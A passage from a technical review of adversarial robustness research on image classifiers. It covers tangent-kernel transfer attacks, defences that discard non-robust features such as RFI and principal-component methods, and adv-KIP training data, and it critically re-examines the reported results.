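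Humayun and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* that accuracy under PGD attack can start to rise after about 10,000 steps of standard training, long after the network has learned to classify clean test images. After 200,000 steps it nearly equalled clean accuracy. They call this delayed robustness, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also shows it in a fully connected network with residual connections on MNIST. If the robustness is real, stopping early would be the wrong advice for these networks.

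*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the networks are less robust than they seem and that the effect is a by-product of overtraining. Gradient masking is one plausible cause of the apparent robustness. The factor σ(f(x)) − ŷ in the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as a network becomes more confident in the correct label, and once the computer rounds it to zero, PGD has no direction to follow. Gradient-free attacks, or attacks that use the outputs before the sigmoid, would show how much of the late rise in robustness is real.

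## Can the kernel attack a network without access to it?

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the trained network's loss, so an attacker normally needs the network's weights or a substitute network that imitates it. In the fixed-kernel regime, the closed form gives this gradient without either. Tsilivis and Kempe used this gradient to build an attack and found that the attack works about as well against very wide networks as FGSM does with the networks' own gradients. Researchers have hardly tested the attack on ordinary networks.

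### From the closed form to a perturbation

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient of the kernel prediction at training time t is ∇ₓfₜ(x) times the familiar factor σ(fₜ(x)) − ŷ, whose sign is always −y. FGSM keeps only the signs, which gives

x̃ = x − yε · sign(∇ₓfₜ(x)).

The attack lowers the output for an image labelled +1 and raises it for an image labelled −1. Any other loss that falls as y fₜ(x) rises would give the same perturbation. Tsilivis and Kempe call this the optimal one-step attack, which is true if fₜ is close to linear within the perturbation budget.

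To write the gradient in kernel terms, collect everything that does not depend on x into a list of n coefficients,

a(t) = Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))) Y.

Then

∇ₓfₜ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(t) ∇ₓΘ(x, xⱼ).

The attacker computes the coefficients once and reuses them for every image. The earlier example had two training images, with labels +1 and −1 and a kernel value of 0.9 between them. Their coefficients at convergence are 10 and −10, so an attack on a new image with label +1 makes it less similar to the first training image and more similar to the second.

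For the two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer learns, differentiating the kernel gives

∇ₓΘ(x, x′) = (1/2 − α/2π) x′ + (cos α / (2π sin α)) (x′ − cos α (‖x′‖/‖x‖) x),

where α is the angle between x and x′. Before FGSM takes the signs, the perturbation is thus a weighted sum of the training images plus a multiple of the attacked image itself. The formula fails at α = 0, where the kernel has a sharp peak, so it does not apply directly to the training images.

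With several classes, the kernel predictor has one output fₜ,ᵣ for each class r. Let pᵣ be the probability that the softmax function assigns to class r. The perturbation is then

ε · sign(Σᵣ pᵣ (∇ₓfₜ,ᵣ(x) − ∇ₓfₜ,ᵧ(x))).

The attack raises the outputs of the wrong classes relative to the correct one, giving more weight to wrong classes to which the predictor already assigns higher probability. Tsilivis and Kempe also derive a version that weights all wrong classes equally and another that targets only the wrong class whose output can rise most relative to the correct one. They saw little difference between the approaches in practice.

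### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs to know the architecture, including how its weights are initialised and scaled, because this determines the kernel. The attacker also needs the labelled training set and the true label of the attacked image. Unless they assume that training converges, they need a rough idea of how long it lasts. The attack doesn't require the network's weights, queries to the network, or a substitute model, so an attacker could compute the perturbations before training begins.

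Tsilivis and Kempe write in their appendix that the attack needs no test labels, but the label y appears in the formula. One could replace y with the kernel's own prediction, sign fₜ(x). This gives the same perturbation whenever the kernel is right, but pushes the image towards the correct class when the kernel is wrong.

An attacker can usually get the label by looking at the picture, but the training set is much harder to get. Li, Guo and Chen, in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, count knowledge of the architecture, the training set or the weights as internal access. Their attacker has none of these and cannot query the model. The attacker in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* does not even have data from the target's distribution. By these standards the kernel attack requires a lot of inside knowledge, even though it never uses the trained model.

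### The transfer experiment

Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units. They fixed the output weights at random values of ±1 and trained only the first layer, whose weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained on either the full MNIST training set or 5,000 cars and 5,000 aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They minimised the squared loss by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 for 100,000 epochs, using three random seeds.

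At intervals during training, they computed the cosine similarity between the network's input gradient and the kernel's, and measured the network's accuracy under two one-step attacks, the kernel attack and FGSM with the network's own gradient. To compare the network and kernel at equal stages of training, they matched epoch 1,000 by hand to a time t in the kernel formula and scaled the other epochs in proportion. The ranges below are approximate readings from their plots.

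| | Cars and aeroplanes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 8/255 | 0.3 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Robust accuracy, own gradients | falls from at most 60% to 0% | below 2% throughout |
| Robust accuracy, kernel attack | similar at every stage | similar at every stage |

The two attacks do equally well even though their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.86, an angle of about 31 degrees. If the two gradients' pixel values are roughly jointly normal, a kernel attack with cosine similarity c changes the network's output by about c times as much as FGSM does, to first order. At 0.86, the kernel attack moves about 17% of the pixel values in the opposite direction from FGSM but still has about 86% of FGSM's effect. A random pattern of signs on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have less than 2% of that effect.

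The MNIST result is weak evidence for the kernel attack. With such a large budget, FGSM had reduced accuracy to below 2% by the first plotted epoch, so a much cruder attack might have matched it. The cars and aeroplanes are a better test because the networks kept some robust accuracy early in training. That accuracy fell at the same rate under both attacks.

Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted each network's initial output f₀ before making these measurements. This removes a source of variation between seeds that a deployed network would still have. f₀ is small here because the starting weights are small, but the gradients may agree less in networks with larger initial outputs.

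They did not compare the kernel attack with the usual alternative, a substitute network trained on the same data. Gradients from different seeds were nearly identical, so a substitute with the same architecture would probably have worked about as well. The kernel attack avoids training a substitute but requires solving a linear system in the Gram matrix, which for 50,000 training images has 2.5 billion entries.

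### How much of the attack comes from non-robust features?

Because fₜ is a sum of partly fitted kernel features, its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Suppose we test each feature alone, sort the features into a robust and a non-robust group, and add up the gradients in each group to get r and q. The perturbation itself does not split neatly, since FGSM takes the sign of r + q. Its effect on the output does, to first order. With s = sign(r + q), the attack lowers y fₜ(x) by

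ε (sᵀr + sᵀq).

The first term is the loss from the robust features, and the second is the loss from the non-robust ones. For an image with two pixels, let r = (0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.5, −0.6). Then s = (1, −1), and the loss is 0.2ε from the robust features and 1.1ε from the non-robust ones, so the non-robust features account for 85% of the attack's effect. An attack aimed only at the robust features would have caused a loss of 0.4ε from them.

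Tsilivis and Kempe illustrate the split with pictures of the feature gradients but do not report these shares. Averaged over a test set, the shares would measure how much of the predictor's vulnerability comes from non-robust features. One could also vary t. At small t, the perturbation comes mainly from features with large eigenvalues, so it should rely more on robust features than a perturbation computed at convergence does.

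### Why adversarial examples transfer between networks

The kernel offers an explanation of why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Two very wide networks with the same architecture, the same training data and small initial outputs learn nearly the same function fₜ, whatever their random starting weights, so their input gradients are nearly the same too. In the experiment, the gradients from different seeds all clustered around the kernel's gradient, as this explanation predicts.

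Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the explanation might extend to fully connected networks of different depths, because the kernel at each depth is a fairly simple function of the kernel one layer shallower. The polynomial formula of Karkada and colleagues gives another reason to expect this, since it implies that all these kernels have approximately the same eigenfunctions. Both arguments still need a direct test, which the transfer experiment did not provide because it always used the kernel of the attacked architecture.

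Gradient similarity also correlates with transfer outside the fixed-kernel regime. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared several classifiers on a two-digit MNIST task and found that pairs of models with more similar gradients, measured by cosine similarity, also had more similar adversarial perturbations. But transfer also depends on the size of the target model's gradients. If they are small, even a perfectly aligned perturbation may not change the output enough to flip its sign.

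Two networks can have aligned gradients without having learned the same useful features. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs, giving the networks in each pair different starting weights and batches of images. Before training, their adversarial directions were almost 90 degrees apart. After one training step, the average angle was below 40 degrees, although both networks were still at 50% accuracy. Similar effects appeared in a convolutional network and in VGG11, a larger convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs of goldfish and white sharks.

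The kernel formula also predicts alignment before the networks have learned to classify. After a small amount of training from zero output,

fₜ(x) ≈ ηt Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ) yⱼ,

which does not depend on the starting weights. BenShmuel's networks were probably outside the fixed-kernel regime, however, because they used the Adam optimiser, whose first steps are large. BenShmuel attributes the effect to similar first-layer updates that overwhelm the random starting weights, and expects it even when the data are pure noise. The reported angles also ignore sign: an angle of 150 degrees counts as 30, although a perturbation in nearly the opposite direction would help the other network instead of fooling it. Some of the measured alignment may therefore not produce transfer.

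Fully trained ordinary networks can differ much more than the kernel explanation suggests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports near-zero similarity between the adversarial sensitivities of ordinarily trained classifiers, and PGD examples transferred poorly between them. Training for the same task is therefore not enough to make ordinary networks share their weaknesses. Adversarially trained classifiers were more alike, and PGD examples transferred better between them, even across architectures.

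*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between source and target models depended more on a shared backbone architecture for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for another. Architecture and data also determine fₜ. But the kernel formula assumes random starting weights, so it does not cover models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

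### Evidence beyond very wide networks

Later papers sometimes describe the attack without mentioning how narrow the experiments were. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) credits Tsilivis and Kempe with empirical proof that adversarial examples generated from tangent kernels transfer. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) write that the attack performs almost as well as PGD and can fool other types of models. The only other tangent-kernel attack they know of comes from *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021). It slightly alters training images so that networks trained on them generalise badly.

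For the comparison with PGD, Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite *The NTK Adversary*, an earlier manuscript by Tsilivis and Kempe. The transfer experiment in the published paper compares the kernel attack only with FGSM. This makes no difference at the end of training, when the kernel attack already reduces accuracy to 0%. Earlier in training, PGD might find errors that both one-step attacks miss. The published experiment also does not support the claim about other types of models, because its kernel and networks have the same architecture.

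Tsilivis and Kempe call for a thorough study across architectures, kernels and datasets. There has been little sign of one since 2022, and Hou and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the robustness of tangent-kernel models after standard training was still largely unexplored.

The attack will probably be weaker on ordinary networks. The kernel of a practical network often moves towards the target function during training (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026). The attack uses the kernel at initialisation, so its gradient may match the network's less and less as training proceeds. Recomputing the kernel after training would require the network's weights, and an attacker who has those can run PGD instead.

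The amount of computation is another obstacle. Attacking one image requires the derivative of its kernel value with every training image, which is about 31 million numbers for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A closed-form derivative makes this manageable for the two-layer network. For architectures without a closed-form kernel, Tsilivis and Kempe propose averaging the empirical tangent kernels of several randomly initialised networks and using automatic differentiation on the average. This takes more computation, and the averaged kernel still describes only the start of training.

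A useful test would attack a deep convolutional network trained with an ordinary learning rate, using the initial kernel and, separately, a substitute network trained on the same data. If only the substitute succeeded, changes in the kernel during training would be the likely reason. If both failed, the network could still be vulnerable. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* points out that poor transfer can mean only that the source and target are badly matched.

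## Does discarding the non-robust features make a model robust?

A kernel predictor is a sum of features, so one can delete the non-robust ones and keep the rest. In the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates, deleting x₂ from the fully trained predictor raises robust accuracy from 47.7% to 71% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 100% to 75%. Researchers have tried similar approaches on images, using kernel features, directions in a network's last layer, and the principal components of the pixels. Some attempts improved robustness slightly, but none turned an ordinary image classifier into a robust one.

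### Robust features from a distance graph

Instead of deleting fragile features, one can try to construct robust ones from the start. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, look for functions that vary between data points but hardly change when an attacker moves the points. They ignore the labels at this stage. They draw a graph with one node per data point and connect two points if the distance between them is at most T. The graph's Laplacian matrix L has each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each connected pair. For any list v of scores, one per point,

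vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over the connected pairs.

The first eigenvector gives every point the same score and has eigenvalue 0. The second, v₂, minimises the sum among all score vectors with unit norm and mean zero, so neighbouring points tend to get similar scores. The feature's value at each data point is that point's entry in v₂. Here the smoothest functions have the smallest eigenvalues, whereas in the Gram matrix they have the largest.

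Suppose an attacker moves every point by up to ε, which changes the list of scores from F to F′. The distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε, so the new graph lies between the graphs with thresholds T − 2ε and T + 2ε. Write λ⁻ and λ⁺ for the eigenvalues of these two graphs, numbered from the smallest. Garg and colleagues prove that, if one may flip the sign of the whole list,

‖F − F′‖ ≤ 2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)).

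Two unit vectors are never more than √2 apart if the sign of either can be flipped, so the bound is informative only when the ratio under the root is below 1/4. For two well-separated clusters, the bound is zero, so the feature does not change. If points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, a threshold of T = 6ε gives a graph with two separate parts that no allowed perturbation can join, and λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻ are both zero.

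Garg and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If any suitably varying function changes by at most δ under perturbations of size ε, the spectral feature with threshold 2ε/3 changes by at most

δ · √(8(d + 1)/(λ₃ − λ₂))

under perturbations of size ε/6. Here d is the largest number of neighbours that any point has within distance ε, and λ₂ and λ₃ belong to the graph with threshold ε/3. At the budgets used for photographs, hardly any two images are that close together. The graph then has almost no edges, λ₂ and λ₃ are both zero, and the bound is infinite. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful bound would often require an extremely large dataset.

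They tested the features on 11,000 MNIST images, using a linear classifier on 20 eigenvectors. In the better of two versions, an edge joins every pair of images, weighted by the Gaussian kernel exp(−0.1‖x − x′‖²). The smallest eigenvalues of the rescaled Laplacian correspond to the largest eigenvalues of a normalised kernel matrix, so the features are closely related to leading kernel features, though not those of a tangent kernel.

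For large enough perturbations, this classifier was more accurate than a small adversarially trained network. However, the comparison favours the spectral features, because all the perturbations were computed from the adversarially trained network's own weights and then transferred to the spectral classifier. Attacking the spectral classifier directly would require differentiating through an eigenvector computation on the whole dataset, which Garg and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. They warn that stronger attacks might lower the accuracy.

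### Keeping only the most robust kernel features

Tsilivis and Kempe tried deletion directly on tangent kernels. They ranked the features by their individual robust accuracy under FGSM and kept the r most robust, with their original eigenvalues. The new predictor is simply the sum of the kept features,

f′ᵣ(x) = Σ f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), over the r best-ranked i.

They increased r step by step and measured accuracy on clean images, under attacks on f′ᵣ itself, and under perturbations computed from the full kernel. The attack on f′ᵣ itself matters most, because a perturbation computed from the full kernel partly follows the gradients of features that f′ᵣ no longer contains, so it is usually weaker against f′ᵣ than a direct attack.

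For cars and aeroplanes, discarding the non-robust features improved robustness somewhat, and robustness peaked at an intermediate r across several kernels. On ten-class MNIST, no choice of r gave useful accuracy without losing robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are probably not enough for robust classification, and that some change to the training data, as in adversarial training, seems necessary.

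The test does not fully support this conclusion for MNIST. A single kernel feature can predict only two of the ten digits, so its robust accuracy is a poor measure of how useful it would be in combination with others. The ranking can also favour features that are stable but nearly constant. A fairer procedure would add, at each step, the feature that most improves the robust accuracy of the sum of the selected features.

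Another limitation, on both datasets, is that each feature is either kept whole or deleted, when it could instead be given a smaller weight. With the two Gaussian coordinates, stopping training at t = 10, when x₂ has only a tenth of its final weight, does better on both measures than deleting x₂. The failure on MNIST is therefore evidence against selecting features, but not against every way of recombining them.

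### Robust Feature Inference

Robust Feature Inference (RFI), the defence of Singh and colleagues, applies the same idea to the last layer of a trained network. The network's output for class c is β_cᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of p activations in the last hidden layer. RFI changes only the output weights, as follows:

1. Compute Σ, the average of φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ over the training images, and find its eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ.
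2. For each class c, give each eigenvector the score λᵢ(β_cᵀuᵢ)² and select the K eigenvectors with the highest scores.
3. Combine the selections of all classes, and project every β_c onto the space that these eigenvectors span.

K is normally the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the combined selection contains between 10 and 100 of a ResNet-18's 512 eigenvectors, depending on how much the classes overlap. The new weights replace the old ones, so the network takes no longer to run than before.

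As noted earlier, the part of the output that comes from direction uᵢ is a feature of the last layer's kernel when the network fits the labels exactly. A least-squares fit is enough. For a single output, let A be the p-by-n table whose columns are the activations φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), so that Σ = AAᵀ/n and the Gram matrix is AᵀA. For each non-zero λᵢ, the Gram matrix has an eigenvector vᵢ with eigenvalue nλᵢ, and

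Avᵢ = √(nλᵢ) uᵢ.

The least-squares weights are β = (AAᵀ)⁻¹AY, so βᵀuᵢ = vᵢᵀY/√(nλᵢ). Substituting both facts into the formula for a kernel feature gives

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (nλᵢ)⁻¹ φ(x)ᵀA vᵢ vᵢᵀY = (βᵀuᵢ)(uᵢᵀφ(x)).

The same substitution simplifies the score:

λᵢ(βᵀuᵢ)² = (vᵢᵀY)²/n.

With labels of ±1, this is the share of the training labels that feature i accounts for. The eigenvalue cancels, so RFI would rank a feature with a tiny eigenvalue above one with a large eigenvalue if the first fitted more of the labels. Real classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which does not give least-squares weights, but the score still equals the average squared contribution of direction uᵢ to the output over the training images. It therefore measures how much the network uses a direction, not how easily an attacker can change it.

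### What the theorem supports

Singh and colleagues derive the score from a lower bound on robustness, their Theorem 3.2. They assume that the label for class c is y_c = β_cᵀφ(x) plus independent noise of variance at most σ², and that φ moves at most L times as far as the input. For a matrix M that transforms the activations and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of Δ, the theorem states that

E[min over δ of y_c β_cᵀMφ(x + δ)] ≥ β_cᵀΣMβ_c − LΔ ‖M‖ ‖β_c‖ √(σ² + β_cᵀΣβ_c).

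The first term on the right is the correlation between label and output without an attack. The second is a bound on the damage an attacker can do. When M projects onto a set of eigenvectors, ‖M‖ is 1 and the second term is the same for every set. The first term is then the sum of the eigenvectors' scores.

No score is negative, so the bound is highest when M keeps all p eigenvectors, and the theorem gives no reason to discard any of them. Singh and colleagues define the "information" in a set of features as its correlation with the label without an attack, which is again the sum of the scores. The rankings by robustness and by information agree because they use the same number, though Singh and colleagues present the agreement as evidence that robust features are also informative.

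The two Gaussian coordinates show what the score misses. Let φ(x) = x, so L = 1, and let the target be x₁ + 10x₂ without noise. The variances are 1 and 0.01 and the weights 1 and 10, so both coordinates have a score of exactly 1. For a linear model, one can also compute the left-hand side of the theorem exactly. With Δ = 0.1, the results are:

| Coordinates kept | Lower bound from Theorem 3.2 | Exact value |
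|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | −0.42 | 0.89 |
| x₂ only | −0.42 | −0.13 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Deleting x₂ is slightly better according to the exact calculation, but keeping both features is better according to the bound. The two differ because the exact penalty contains ‖Mβ_c‖, the length of the remaining weights, which the theorem replaces with the larger ‖M‖‖β_c‖. The only benefit of deleting x₂ is that it shortens the weights from about 10 to 1. Singh and colleagues describe the bound as tight up to constants for linear models. Their proof requires β_c to be an eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, which for a projection means M removes nothing from β_c.

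RFI considers only projections onto eigenvectors of Σ. If M may project onto any K-dimensional space, Corollary 3.4 gives the best choice as the top K eigenvectors of

B_c = ½(β_cβ_cᵀΣ + Σβ_cβ_cᵀ).

Singh and colleagues consider this version more robust in theory but too expensive, since it requires a separate eigendecomposition for each class. In fact it requires none. Multiplying any vector by B_c gives a combination of β_c and Σβ_c, so B_c has rank at most two. Its only possible non-zero eigenvalues are

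½(β_cᵀΣβ_c ± ‖β_c‖ ‖Σβ_c‖),

and at most one of them, the one with the plus sign, is positive. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are at right angles to β_c when the rank is two, so including them does not change the output. Every K from 1 to p − 1 therefore gives the same predictor for class c, with weights

½(β_c + (‖β_c‖/‖Σβ_c‖) Σβ_c).

This formula averages the old weights with a second set that emphasises directions of high variance. It makes fragile directions relatively less important without deleting them. In the Gaussian example, the weights change from (1, 10) to (5.5, 5.5). The resulting classifier has 78.2% accuracy and 72.2% robust accuracy, almost the same as early stopping at t = 10 and better on both measures than keeping x₁ alone. Whether this would also help a deep network is an open question, but testing it would take little computation.

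### How much robustness RFI adds

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with K = 10. The first three networks are ResNet-18s, which Singh and colleagues attacked with 40 steps of PGD. The other two are larger WideResNet-28-10s from a public leaderboard, one by Carmon and colleagues (2019) and one by Wang and colleagues (2023). Singh and colleagues attacked these two with AutoAttack.

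| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after RFI | Robust accuracy, before and after RFI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% |
| Standard training on robustified images | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% |
| WideResNet, Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% → 89.60% | 59.53% → 60.72% |
| WideResNet, Wang and colleagues | 92.44% → 92.33% | 67.31% → 67.29% |

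The standard network is the clearest test of whether discarding features can make a model robust. After RFI, it still classifies 88.53% of clean images correctly, so the remaining directions carry most of the information about the class. But an attacker can still cause an error on more than 95% of images, so those directions must themselves be fragile. This is plausible because each activation depends on the pixels through all the earlier layers, which RFI leaves unchanged.

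In the adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy falls by only a few tenths of a point, which suggests there was little to delete. Singh and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of Σ drop sharply after the first ten. They relate this to neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer activations to cluster around their class averages late in training. Building a narrow last layer from the start does not raise robust accuracy as RFI does. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 with an extra hidden layer of 10 units reached 42.43%, compared with 42.73% for a layer of 512 units and 43.53% for the 512-unit layer with RFI.

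Deletion works worse in earlier layers. When Singh and colleagues applied RFI to the second-to-last layer, robust accuracy fell from 42.20% to 36.06%. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), whose method keeps only the neurons ranked most important, also reports that masking neurons in earlier layers of a ResNet-18 disrupted feature extraction, which sharply reduced clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy too.

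The PGD figures are too unreliable to establish a gain of one or two points. The PGD-trained network had 42.20% accuracy on adversarial examples made against it directly, but only 34.80% on examples made against its RFI version. A transferred attack should not normally fool a network more often than a direct one, so PGD must have missed many perturbations that fool the original network. In the same comparison, the accuracy of a network trained with a different adversarial loss fell from 40.01% to 3.92%. Singh and colleagues conclude that RFI produces stronger adversarial examples, but the figures also mean that accuracy under the direct attack greatly overstated the robustness of both networks.

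Calibration makes RFI's gains look larger than they are. Singh and colleagues report larger gains, roughly 4 to 9 points, for networks whose outputs they first divided by a constant so that the predicted probabilities better matched the actual error rates. Dividing all outputs by the same positive number cannot change the predicted class, so it cannot change true robust accuracy. Yet the PGD-trained network with RFI scored 43.29% under attack without calibration and 50.08% with it. On adversarial examples made for the calibrated network without RFI, the same network scored 41.38%. The extra gain therefore comes mostly from a weaker attack.

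AutoAttack gives better evidence, though the reported figures are not fully consistent. It counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. With RFI, the network of Carmon and colleagues has an accuracy of 60.21% under one of these attacks, so its AutoAttack accuracy should be no higher, but the table lists 60.72%. With the lower figure, the gain from RFI would be at most 0.68 points instead of 1.19. For four CIFAR-100 networks with K = 100, the reported gains are between 0.13 and 0.28 points. RFI may well improve robustness slightly without adding computation at inference, but nearly all of these networks' robustness came from adversarial training.

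### Earlier defences based on principal components

Researchers had tried discarding low-variance directions before anyone applied the idea to tangent kernels. For a linear kernel on centred images, the kernel features correspond to principal components, and the components with low variance have the smallest eigenvalues.

Some early defences only tried to detect adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that such images vary more than clean ones along the later principal components. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the difference on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits. The last 74 of the 784 components therefore contain practically no variance, and an attack that changes the border stands out. They found no detectable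 difference on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by changing only the leading components.

*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) later reported a detection rate of 93.36% with another measure based on principal components. Such a detector also needs to be tested against attackers who try to evade it, because Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detection methods they examined with attacks designed for those methods.

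In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues instead trained classifiers on only the leading principal components. An attacker who knew about the defence needed changes up to five times as large, while accuracy on clean data usually fell by 0.5 to 2 points. The researchers acknowledged that the defence did not stop every attack.

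Carlini and Wagner confirmed the gain in robustness but showed that it had been measured against a weak baseline. They trained 26 small fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components of MNIST. The most robust used 25 components, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large on average as fooling the network that used all 784. It was still less robust and less accurate than almost any ordinary convolutional network. To compare networks with the same architecture, they then projected each image onto the leading components, converted it back into pixels and trained a convolutional network on the results. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

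*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that dimensionality reduction is a poor fit for image classification because it removes detailed information that a classifier needs. The paper recommends it for novelty detection, where a model only has to decide whether an image belongs to one known class.

Bhagoji and colleagues also describe a less drastic alternative. For a linear support vector machine, which finds a separating boundary while penalising large weights, transforming the data by an invertible matrix B has the same effect as changing the penalty from ½wᵀw to

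½wᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹w.

If B shrinks a direction by a factor of 10, a given weight on that direction is penalized 100 times as much. Deleting the direction is equivalent to making the penalty infinite. With a finite penalty, the classifier can still use a fragile feature if it is useful enough. The right penalty depends on how far the attacker can move the input.

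## Can non-robust features be removed from the training data?

Instead of deleting features from a trained model, one could change the training data so that ordinary training produces a robust predictor. Ilyas and colleagues attempted this with their robustified images, but making them required an adversarially trained network. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) introduced adv-KIP, which uses the tangent kernel instead. Some networks trained on the resulting images kept remarkably high accuracy under FGSM and PGD, but stronger attacks reduced it to almost zero.

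### Optimising the images

Shrinking a non-robust feature in the training data can make the trained model less robust. In the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates, regression gives the non-robust coordinate x₂ ten times the weight of x₁. If we halve x₂ in every training image and keep the labels, regression doubles the weight on x₂, which offsets the change in the training images but lowers robust accuracy on unaltered test images from 47.7% to below 38%. Multiplying x₂ by ten in the training images instead makes the two weights equal, which raises robust accuracy to the 72.2% found earlier for equal weights.

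For images, adv-KIP searches for useful edits by gradient descent. Let X_S and Y_S be the images and labels to optimise. The kernel predictor that fits them is

f_S(x) = Θ(x, X_S) Θ(X_S, X_S)⁻¹ Y_S.

This formula contains the training images explicitly, so one can differentiate the prediction with respect to their pixels. With a second set of images X_T and labels Y_T as targets, the aim is

min over X_S, Y_S of ‖Y_T − f_S(X_T + δ*)‖,

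where δ* is the allowed perturbation that maximises the loss L(f_S(X_T + δ), Y_T). The problem has two levels, the choice of data and the attack. A finite network would add a third, because one would have to train it on each candidate dataset before attacking it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, take on the three-level problem and prove that their method finds a robust dataset in a simplified model of robust and non-robust features.

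The adv-KIP loop runs as follows:

1. Draw the images to optimise from the training set, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Draw a batch of target images from the training set.
3. Attack the targets with PGD, using the cross-entropy loss of f_S.
4. Take one gradient step on the pixels of X_S, and optionally on the labels Y_S, to lower the loss on the attacked targets.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer rises.

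The method extends Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), which uses a similar loop without the attack to compress a large training set into a small one. Compression alone gives no robustness. Under FGSM, kernel predictors fitted to ordinary KIP data had 0% accuracy on MNIST and at most 2.5% on CIFAR-10.

No step of the loop identifies or deletes a kernel feature, although Tsilivis and colleagues describe the goal as erasing non-robust features. Changing the images changes the Gram matrix, which may change every feature at once. The loop optimizes the images only for low loss under the attack in step 3.

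### Large gains against FGSM and PGD

With a three-layer fully connected kernel and 40,000 MNIST images, adv-KIP raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 from 0.07% to 42.94%. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.46% to 97.67%, and the optimised digits still resembled the originals closely. The table gives results for other kernels on the original test images, with the usual perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 8/255.

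| Dataset and kernel | Optimised images | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 | 96.31% | 94.82% | 76.62% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 7 layers | 30,000 | 97.21% | 67.04% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 2 layers | 40,000 | 59.65% | 20.49% | 20.37% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | 60.14% | 36.44% | 36.30% |

Cagnetta and colleagues write that solutions found with the tangent kernel also work on real networks for problems such as dataset compression and data poisoning. Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether adv-KIP data transfers too by training fully connected networks on it, with 1,024 units per layer. Their figures are more mixed than their statement that the networks matched or exceeded the kernels in every case. On CIFAR-10, the three-layer network had 39.15% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the kernel, but its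 clean accuracy was only 46.33%. On MNIST, the seven-layer network had 40.70% accuracy under PGD, about ten points less than its kernel, although it faced 40 attack steps instead of ten.

Convolutional networks appeared to do much better. A small network with three convolutional layers had 72.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.03% under PGD. This result is suspiciously good, because the kernel that produced the data had only 36.30%, and the strongest of the ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* has 70.69%.

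### Why the robustness disappears

AutoAttack showed that almost none of this robustness was real. Each cell below gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD and then under AutoAttack, both with a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

| Network | Trained on adv-KIP images | Trained on robustified images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 67.03% → 0.00% | 52.91% → 0.00% | 31.49% → 26.18% |
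| AlexNet | 49.06% → 0.89% | 25.64% → 0.02% | 24.41% → 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 53.18% → 0.27% | 34.64% → 0.40% | 24.88% → 24.09% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.20% → 0.00% | 7.35% → 0.00% | 39.17% → 35.35% |

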